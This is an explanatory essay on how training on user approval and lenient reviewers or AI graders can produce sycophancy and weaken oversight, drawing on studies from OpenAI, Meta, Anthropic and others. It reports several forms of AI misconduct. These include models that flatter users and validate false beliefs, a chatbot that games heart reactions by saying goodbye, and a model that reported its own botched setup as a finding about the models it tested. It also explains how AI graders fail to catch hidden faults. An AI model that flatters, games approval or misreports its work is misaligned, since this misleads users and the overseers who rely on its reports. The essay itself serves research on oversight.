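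Raters who like a warm tone might also make a model more sycophantic, even if they never choose a false answer over a true one. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. The link to raters is an inference, because the experiment trained models for warmth rather than approval.

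Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested biased approval more directly, using a language model in place of human raters. They chose 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had another model write scoring instructions for each. Some instructions rewarded agreement outright. For example, those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

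They then trained one 3-billion-parameter model on each set of instructions and another on an opposite set that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the opposite versions. The difference is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It also grew with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000, as would be expected if optimisation amplifies a fixed bias in the reward.

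These values were the worst cases, because the researchers had searched for ones that would make a judge favour sycophancy. Values picked at random sometimes increased that preference and sometimes reduced it.

Some sycophancy doesn't come from rewards. In the same paper, putting a short profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 finished models, with no further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

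### Learning from polite users

In all these experiments, someone compared answers or scored them against instructions. Kongsilp studied a looser kind of approval, what users say at the end of a conversation. Besides the airline experiment, Kongsilp ran a long series of experiments in a simulated shop. A model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests a day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to please the shopper. A regular exam on 50 other requests scored the model from 0 to 100.

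In the ideal case, where lessons were chosen by the true outcome, the model's score rose from about 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then had a separate model choose the lessons by reading the shoppers' reactions. The shoppers behaved somewhat like real people, in that some complained or gave vague replies and some gave up politely.

After the first night, the scores of three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. Each of the three failed runs had trained on one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up and the reader mistook this for success. One of these users was the shopper mentioned at the start, who thanked the agent "for trying".

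The collapsed models had mostly stopped buying things. They completed a purchase on 4% of exam tasks, compared with 19% for an untrained model and 99% for the ideal version. The experiment shows how undeserved approval can teach failure, but it doesn't demonstrate sycophancy, because the models hadn't learned to flatter anyone.

Kongsilp next built a stricter reader, which first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result and scores only those that are. Tested on reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the old reader. It also missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain statements of satisfaction instead of 70%.

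With this reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the ideal of 63. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to 0. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, while the ideal version still scored 62.

Bad lessons don't explain the fading very well, since failures made up only 2–10% of what these four runs learned. Another possible cause is a scarcity of lessons, as the runs learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the ideal case. But some runs in an earlier experiment had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes testing whether scarcity is the cause by limiting the ideal version to two lessons a day.

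Across the 20 runs that used some version of the reader, the first night was critical. Seven runs learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything. A run had at most six lessons on the first night, so one mistake could be a large part of its training. A few bad reactions would matter much less to a developer who combines thousands before each update, unless users repeatedly praise the same kind of failure.

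This happened with the airline and retail customers, who couldn't see the outcome. Even with the stricter reader, about 80% of the agents' lessons were failures that customers had thanked them for.

Before training, Kongsilp checked how well the customers' reactions matched the results. In retail, the reader found clear approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. With the airline, clear approval was more common after failures (30%) than after successes (6%). One likely reason is that some airline requests break the rules, and a customer may thank an agent that seems to comply but be less pleased with one that correctly refuses. If so, this is the kind of uneven leniency that produces sycophancy, but Kongsilp didn't test that explanation.

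The models were very small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and language models or fixed rules produced all the users' reactions. Kongsilp, the sole author, designed the shoppers and built the stricter reader after seeing the old one fail on them. The stricter reader's instructions include an example almost identical to the farewell of the shopper who thanked the agent "for trying". The customer-service tests are more independent because they used customers from an existing benchmark.

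### High approval and a taste for agreement

Inflated approval and a preference for agreement do different kinds of damage. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts succeed, and it learns from every attempt its users approve of. The first three rows of the table use made-up approval rates, and the last uses the rates Kongsilp measured for the airline.

| Users | Approve successes | Approve failures | Approval rate | Failures among the lessons |
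|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 34% | 21% |
| Generous | 95% | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Airline customers | 6% | 30% | 23% | 92% |

As users become more generous, the lessons get closer to a random sample of what the agent already does. In the extreme case, approval carries no information, and 70% of the lessons are failures because 70% of the attempts are. An agent trained on many such lessons would stay roughly the same, but with only a few it could get worse by chance, as some of the shopping agents may have done. The airline customers had the lowest approval rate, but they were more likely to approve failures than successes, so an agent would get worse the more it learned from their approval.

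A high approval rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sycophancy. Comparison data also support this. One answer wins and the other loses, so voters can't rate both generously, yet Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims.

The two problems can make each other worse, however. Suppose a correction is better than agreement by 1, and agreement gets a bonus of 0.5. Raters will pick the correction 62% of the time, and the bonus does little harm. If generous scoring shrinks the difference in quality to 0.2 but leaves the bonus unchanged, they will pick the correction only 43% of the time, and the reward model learns to favour agreement.

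A scale with a low maximum can have the same effect. In the earlier example, with β at 2, a few excellent corrections scored 3 and brought agreement down to 26%. If the scale stopped at 1, those corrections would score no higher than any agreeing answer, and agreement would rise to 85%. The model would be much more sycophantic even though the raters' taste for agreement was the same.

Both examples assume that generous ratings hide differences in quality but not the preference for agreement. That seems plausible if raters notice warmth at once but have to check whether an answer is true. None of the training experiments above varied generosity and the preference for agreement separately, for instance by training one model on ratings that were generous to everything and another on ratings that were generous only to agreement.

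## What approval data from deployed assistants shows

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the release had gone wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

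OpenAI trains these models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

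A new reward can have this effect even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose a correction scores 1 point higher than a flattering answer on the primary reward and 2 points lower on the thumbs reward. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the correction wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the primary reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company reports no experiment that isolates the cause, such as training two models that differ only in whether they use the thumbs reward. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The incident is therefore decent evidence that thumbs data can contribute to sycophancy, but it gives little indication of how much.

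### Why OpenAI released the update

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results, and it decided to release the model.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The testers judged the model by other standards, so their doubts were more valuable than another favourable result from users.

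In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted focusing "too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in collecting and using feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and consider an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. These plans still left room for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and OpenAI described them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

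### Training a chatbot to win hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained three versions of a chatbot model that differed only in how much weight training gave to "Love" reactions. These are hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply by pressing and holding it.

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies. A label this rare carries at most 0.011 bits of information, far less than even a thumbs button with 97% approval.

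Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with users returning. A 10-percentage-point larger share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback measure was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting to an assistant may well both give hearts and return.

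Meta trained the reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. It oversampled replies with hearts to give the model enough to learn from, since finding that many at the natural rate would have taken about 100 million replies. Every reply without a heart still counted as a negative example, even if the user was fully satisfied and simply closed the app.

Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average scores nevertheless had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users gave hearts in live tests. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped with refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

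They then trained the three chatbot versions with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Users randomly assigned to each version sent it at least a million prompts.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
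| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The smaller gain is uncertain because Han and colleagues calculated its significance (p = 0.034) as if every prompt were independent. They randomised users, not prompts, and a few users can give many of the hearts. The 28% gain could stay significant even with a much wider margin of error.

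The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages don't mean much because a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero. A drop of 0.25 means that if two answers differed by that much, annotators should prefer the more helpful one about 56% of the time.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Training for hearts made the chatbot more cheerful and increased its use of exclamation marks, but barely changed the length of its replies. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, and did the same after each of the next two messages.

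Users often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If only people who like a reply give it a heart, then

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user gives a heart, if they like it)

Training can increase positive feedback by improving the model's answers. It can also teach the model to say goodbye, which can make people more likely to react because it imitates the moment when satisfied people tend to do so.

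Ending conversations early could also increase the rate of hearts, even if no more users were satisfied. Suppose each conversation has ten replies and one conversation in 100 ends with a heart, which makes one heart per 1,000 replies. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight replies instead, the rate becomes one per 800, a 25% increase. Some of Meta's 28% gain could have come about this way, since the test measured hearts per prompt.

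The experiment by Han and colleagues shows that training on users' approval can change a model's manner and teach it when people click the heart, while making its answers less helpful by another measure. It doesn't establish that hearts cause sycophancy, because they did not test whether the chatbot agreed with false beliefs more often.

The main problem was probably not that hearts apply to single replies. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues kept one response from each pair in a public set of comparisons and labelled it as the winner or the loser. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But unlike hearts, these labels were evenly balanced and came from annotators who had seen both answers.

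### A Meta team that avoided direct optimisation

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to use the characters more, so it had an obvious reason to train on their reactions. It still decided that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

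- **Late reactions:** people often ignore the thumbs-up while a character asks clarifying questions, then click when it gives a concrete answer. The reward model learns to prefer long answers to questions, even if a question made the good answer possible.
- **Endings:** people tend to click at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The reward model learns to value the pleasantries. Nie and colleagues compare this to the GPT-4o incident.
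- **Different tasks:** the balance of positive and negative reactions varies between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. The reward model can predict approval by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- **Earlier mood:** signs that a user was happy earlier in the conversation help to predict approval of the latest reply, so the reward model pays too much attention to them.

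These biases harm training in different ways. The task and the earlier mood are the same for every candidate reply to a message, so any approval they add cancels when training compares those replies. But a reward model that relies on them has learned little about the replies themselves. Length and pleasantries vary between candidate replies, so training will push the assistant towards longer replies with more pleasantries.

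The team's main reward came from annotators' comparisons, which it could filter so that length or emoji didn't decide the winner. It tried five user signals and kept two as extra scores for choosing training examples: thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. A model wrote several replies to a real message, the scoring models ranked them, and the best reply became an example for the next version if it scored above a threshold.

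Rewarding continued conversation should discourage needless goodbyes, though it could also encourage a character to keep people talking for no good reason. Choosing among candidate replies isn't safe by itself, since Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four candidates and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye. The amount of selection probably matters more. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps with the heart reward, whereas Nie's team rebuilt its set of chosen examples once for each new version.

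The team's version 12 was a failure. Its reward model scored that version's replies higher 70.7% of the time on messages from the public, an unusually large win, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a live test, a measure of how many people engaged barely changed, and a measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against an imperfect reward model, and now aims to keep such win rates below 65%.

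Nie and colleagues cite this failure as one reason not to optimise user signals directly. The failure only weakly supports that decision, because the test didn't isolate the effect of thumbs or any other user signal. The four biases are better reasons, although the team presents them as observations from development, not results from controlled tests.

### Approval of conversations that undermine judgment

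In these projects, developers chose to train on approval. A study by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto asked what users already approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, values that weren't really their own, or actions they might regret. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in preference data.)

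The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- **Reality distortion:** Claude confirms a doubtful belief, such as a user's theory that colleagues are conspiring against them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user relies on Claude to decide what is right or who is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by asking for the exact words of a breakup message.

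Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, appearing in about one in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged conversations with the overall share. The paper's text gives the direction of each difference, and a chart shows the sizes.

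| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above the overall approval rate | Above |
| Value judgment | Above | Well below |
| Action | Above | Well below |

People liked these conversations more than average until there were signs that a judgment or action had gone wrong. Some users sent a message Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, and they continued to approve of the conversations.

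The researchers did not follow the same people over time, so this is not a true before-and-after comparison. Part of the reversal comes from how they found their cases. They identified distorted actions partly by looking for regret, and a person who has just expressed regret is likely to click thumbs-down. Someone who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result might not be counted in the "actually happened" column.

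The cases were also rare. In the December sample, actual action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations and actual reality distortion in 0.048%. At those rates, 500,000 conversations would contain about 90 cases of the first and 240 of the second, though rated conversations may include more.

The higher approval of conversations with only the potential for harm is stronger evidence, and Sharma and colleagues found it in every subject area. But there are possible explanations other than a preference for being misled. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who stay that long probably already like the assistant. Bad relationship advice also takes longer to fail than broken code, which users rate down within minutes. And because each rating applied to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

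### Whether the preference passes into training

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, favored disempowering replies as users did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model pick the best. The share of disempowering replies changed little when the model picked from more candidates. The preference model didn't steer away from disempowering replies, but it didn't favor them as strongly as the raw thumbs ratings suggested.

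One example from this test raises a question about the standard. A tired user who had a report due and hadn't eaten by early afternoon asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model favoured a reply that told the user to stop and eat, take a short break, and then work for 45 minutes. The researchers' grader classified this reply as disempowering because it gave orders. The lower-scoring reply offered much the same advice but left the decision to the user. Many sensible people would prefer the first reply, and approving of it isn't obviously a mistake.

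In a later analysis, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. It then tried a remedy that doesn't rely on users' approval, writing artificial training examples based on the situations that had led to sycophancy. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship conversations as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too.

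### Who chooses to rate

All these clicks are voluntary, so an approval rate depends on who bothers to click as well as on what people think. If s is the share of users who are satisfied, and c₊ and c₋ are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user will click, then

approval rate among clicks = s·c₊ / (s·c₊ + (1 − s)·c₋)

Suppose 70% of users are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users click a rating button, the approval rate is 48%. Swapping the two click rates raises it to 85%, even though no one's opinion has changed and no one has rated leniently.

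In a summary of the disempowerment study, Anthropic suggests that people mostly rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad, so ordinary ones are underrepresented. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a developer who trained only on hearts would learn mainly from people who use a chatbot for those purposes. Dissatisfied users may also leave without giving feedback, as many marketplace buyers do.

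This makes approval rates from different sources hard to compare. The figures below have different denominators, so a reader who saw only the percentages could conclude almost anything about how generous people are.

| Source | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Meta AI | Hearts as a share of all replies | 0.1% |
| Peng and colleagues, ChatGPT logs | Praise as a share of all follow-up messages | 1% |
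| Peng and colleagues, ChatGPT logs | Praise as a share of follow-ups with a clear verdict | About 6% |
| Filippas and colleagues, online labour market | Perfect scores as a share of rated contracts in 2016 | 85% |

The two figures from ChatGPT logs come from the same messages. Both are far below the marketplace's 85%, but people who write another message often want something fixed, while an employer with a finished contract usually doesn't. Users who click a thumb are somewhere in between, since they can do so at any point and for any reason.

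A developer could reduce the problem by asking a random sample of users to rate a reply and recording who declines. Some would still decline, but the developer would know how many and could compare their later behaviour with that of users who answered.

### Whether approval has inflated over time

The college records, in which the same exam score earned a better grade in later years, are more direct evidence of inflation than any of these studies. OpenAI's account covers a few days around a single release. Nie and colleagues tracked engagement across their versions, but engagement measures use, not how generously people rate.

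The disempowerment study reports a rise in potential for harm, but not in approval. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. Anthropic says its models became less sycophantic with each generation over the same period.

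A change in what people rate could account for some of that rise. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 20 that a researcher would flag and 400 complaints about basic errors. If a better model prevents 300 of those errors and the users who would have complained leave no rating, 700 rated conversations remain. The flagged share then rises from 2% to 2.9%, though the number of flagged conversations is still 20. If everyone except the complainers clicked thumbs-up, approval would rise from 60% to 86%, and that increase would reflect real improvement.

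Meta's heart experiment comes closest to showing inflation. Hearts rose by 28% while the average helpfulness score fell. Users were randomly assigned to the three versions during the same test, so the rise came from the model learning to get more approval from the same kind of people, not from a gradual drift in their standards. Whether this counts as inflation depends on whether quality includes warmth, which someone looking for company may reasonably value and the helpfulness score might not capture.

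Retraining an assistant on millions of past user judgments could raise approval even if users' standards never changed. This route to inflation hardly exists for grades or marketplace ratings, because no one quickly retrains students or sellers on that much feedback.

A developer could test whether users are becoming more generous by keeping one old model unchanged and giving it to a small random share of users every month. If long-standing users approved of it more over time, their standards would probably have loosened, while a fall in approval might mean they had come to expect more, as people training a virtual dog did.

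## How much an approval tells an overseer

Someone who oversees an AI system often has only a reviewer's verdict to go on. How much an approval should reassure them depends on how often the same reviewer approves bad work. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio of an approval = P(approve | sound) / P(approve | unsound)

The likelihood ratio of an approval is the chance that the reviewer approves a sound piece of work divided by the chance that they approve an unsound one. Multiplying the prior odds that the work is sound by this ratio gives the odds after an approval. A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval doesn't change the odds.

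Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of sound work and 85% of unsound work. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.85, or 1.16. If 90% of the work is sound, the odds that a given piece is sound start at 9 to 1. An approval raises them to about 10.5 to 1, which moves the probability from 90% to 91.3%. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.15, or one-fifteenth, which cuts the odds to 0.6 to 1 and the probability to 37.5%.

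It would take about 18 approvals from independent reviewers of this kind to outweigh one rejection. That is a reason to take seriously a lone objection such as the testers' unease before the GPT-4o release. Reviewers who overlook the same faults aren't independent, and their approvals together provide much less evidence.

### What a high approval rate leaves open

The reviewer in this example approves 97.6% of all the work they see. A much more careful reviewer could have exactly the same approval rate:

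| | Lenient reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work that is sound | 90% | 98% |
| Approves sound work | 99% | 99.5% |
| Approves unsound work | 85% | 5% |
| Overall approval rate | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.16 | 19.9 |
| Unsound share of approved work | 8.7% | 0.1% |

A reviewer who approves nearly everything isn't necessarily careless, since most of the work may be sound. To test for carelessness, an overseer can measure how often the reviewer approves work known to be bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement promoting a product the company sells, reports that users of its coding agent approved nearly everything the agent asked to do, and that paid testers let most planted dangerous requests through.

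### People looking for rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even when they aren't trying to protect anyone's feelings. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and study it with visual search tasks, in which people report whether an image contains a target, such as a T among L's or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. In an early experiment with simulated baggage, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

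Even if people never raised a false alarm, an "all clear" would have had a likelihood ratio of about 14 when targets were common (1/0.07) and 3.3 when they were rare (1/0.30). Yet only 0.3% of all-clears would have been wrong when targets were rare, compared with 6.5% when they were common, because there were so few targets to miss. Similarly, when faults become rarer, a smaller share of a reviewer's approvals can be wrong even though the reviewer misses a larger share of the faults.

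*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each set searches with targets on 1–30% of trials, usually 2–5%, against searches with targets on about half. The analysis separated people's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a target from other things, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting one. When targets were rare, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter, a very large shift. Sensitivity didn't reliably change, and the results for professionals such as radiologists didn't reliably differ from those for novices.

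If a reviewer starts requiring more evidence of a fault before rejecting work, but is no better or worse at noticing faults, their approvals become weaker evidence that work is sound and their rejections become stronger evidence that it is unsound. Suppose the signs of a fault add up to a score that averages 0 for sound work and 2 for unsound work, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A reviewer who rejects anything above 1 approves 84% of sound work and 16% of unsound work, so an approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 5.3. A reviewer who rejects only above 2 approves 98% of sound work and 50% of unsound work, so an approval multiplies those odds by only about 2. A rejection now multiplies the odds of a fault by 22, up from 5.3.

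Requiring more evidence before flagging a fault can be reasonable when faults are rare and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, because it reduces the total number of mistakes. It is a bad policy when missing a fault does far more harm than checking sound work twice.

The size of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told that no target had appeared. Reviewers of real work rarely get feedback that quickly, so Caruso and colleagues think that laboratory studies may overstate the problem. In some classification tasks without feedback, people drift the other way and start counting milder cases as targets.

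There is also some dispute about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This is a little hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, because inattentive people should be worse at telling targets from distractors as well as slower to report them.

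Applying these findings to people who review AI output is an inference. Someone searching for a T knows what a T looks like, while a programmer reading an agent's code may not know what form a fault will take. That difference could make rare faults even easier to miss, but these experiments didn't test it.

### AI systems as graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' work, partly because human review is slow and expensive. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how often such graders accept good work and reject bad work. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and annotating five of those sets took about 200 hours.

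Most graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a grader rejects no more than 25% of invalid feedback, its approval has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.75, or 1.33. The first row of the table assumes a grader that accepts exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejects exactly 25% of invalid feedback. The ratios in the other rows are calculated from measured rates.

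| Grader | Accepts valid feedback | Rejects invalid feedback | An approval multiplies the odds of validity by | A rejection multiplies the odds of a fault by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader at the two limits | 96% | 25% | 1.28 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.80 | 3.3 |
| Panel of 14, where four votes reject | 95.5% | 30.9% | 1.38 | 6.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most bad feedback, but also the most good feedback. Its approvals were more informative than the others' and its rejections were less informative, as we would expect if it reported faults more readily.

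This leniency is hard to see from accuracy figures because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. A program that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time, slightly more often than the grader in the first row, which would be right 90.7% of the time. The grader's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale, with 21 AI graders and about 541,000 judgments. Raw agreement overstated the graders' ability to tell good answers from bad ones by tens of percentage points. Consistent graders weren't necessarily accurate either. Two graders in commercial use gave the same verdict over 95% of the time when asked again, but their verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first.

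The graders in *Beyond Consensus* all date from 2025 or earlier, and they judged only one kind of work, so newer models may well reject more. Some evidence suggests that better models are fairer judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight graders and found that the more accurate ones were less swayed by the order of the answers. But one of the stronger models still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Sensitivity to order is also a different bias from leniency, and the trend comes from a single dataset.

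Adding graders helps less than it might seem, because their verdicts can be correlated. In the same paper, when all the graders on a jury came from one model family, their verdicts had correlations of 0.94–0.97 for one family and 0.66–0.71 for another. By the usual formula for correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), ten graders with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. In the Python study, a majority vote of the 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four models veto an item worked better but still let through more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

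### Models that judge their own work

A grader may be especially lenient towards its own output, which matters most when that output isn't good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Some apparent self-preference could be fair judgment, since a strong model's answers are often better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that the bias persists after researchers account for quality, and that it extends to other models in the same family. A grader could also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. To rule that out, a researcher can check whether the grader votes for another model's wrong answers to the same questions just as often.

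An earlier round of Epoch's tests shows another way that self-review can fail. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that misunderstands its task while doing it may well misunderstand it in the same way while checking it, even if it doesn't favor its own work.

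### How a grader's leniency reaches the next model

When developers train a new model on answers that a grader approved, the new model learns from the faults the grader let through. If the grader is equally lenient about every kind of fault, the main effect is slow progress. Filtering a model's answers with a grader whose likelihood ratio is 1.28, as in the first row above, raises the share of sound ones from 30% to only 35%. A grader that accepted 96% of sound answers and 10% of unsound ones would raise it to 80%.

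Uneven leniency does more lasting harm. Suppose a grader approves 96% of sound answers, 10% of answers with obvious faults and 98% of answers with hidden faults, such as a confident but false claim. Suppose also that each new model reproduces the mix of answers the grader approved from the previous model.

| Model | Sound answers | Obvious faults | Hidden faults | Answers the grader approves | Faulty answers the grader rejects |
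|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% | 20% | 79% | 46% |
| Second | 73% | 3% | 25% | 94% | 10% |
| Third | 74% | 0.3% | 26% | 96% | 3% |

The first round of training improves the answers by removing most of the obvious faults. After that, nearly all the remaining faults are ones the grader can't see. Approval rises to 96%, but a quarter of the answers are still wrong, and hidden faults are more common than at the start.

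The grader doesn't change in this example, but its rejection rate for bad work falls from 46% to 3% because training has removed the kinds of bad work it could recognise. The rates are made up, and Jain and colleagues didn't train models on their graders' verdicts, so how quickly this happens in practice is an open question. Reinforcement learning could speed it up, since a policy can search for answers that exploit the grader instead of only copying approved ones.

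### Planting items with known answers

The most direct way to find out how often a reviewer approves bad work is to plant some among the items they review. A precise estimate requires a fair number of planted items. If a reviewer approves 17 of 20 planted items, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%, and an approval could have a likelihood ratio between about 1.0 and 1.5. With 170 of 200, the range for the approval rate narrows to 79–89%.

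Planted items can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which students searched for letters. Scattering extra trials with a target among the real trials raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. In the second of these, false alarms stayed below 2%, so the likelihood ratio of an all-clear rose from roughly 3.2 to 3.9.

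That gain is useful but modest, and it required many planted targets, which made up a quarter of everything the students looked at in the second of those experiments. The benefit also depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the others. In a further experiment, students looked for both T's and O's, and when all the planted targets were of one letter, they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, which may explain this. Similarly, a programmer who keeps meeting planted security holes might get better at spotting security holes but no better at noticing a wrong formula.

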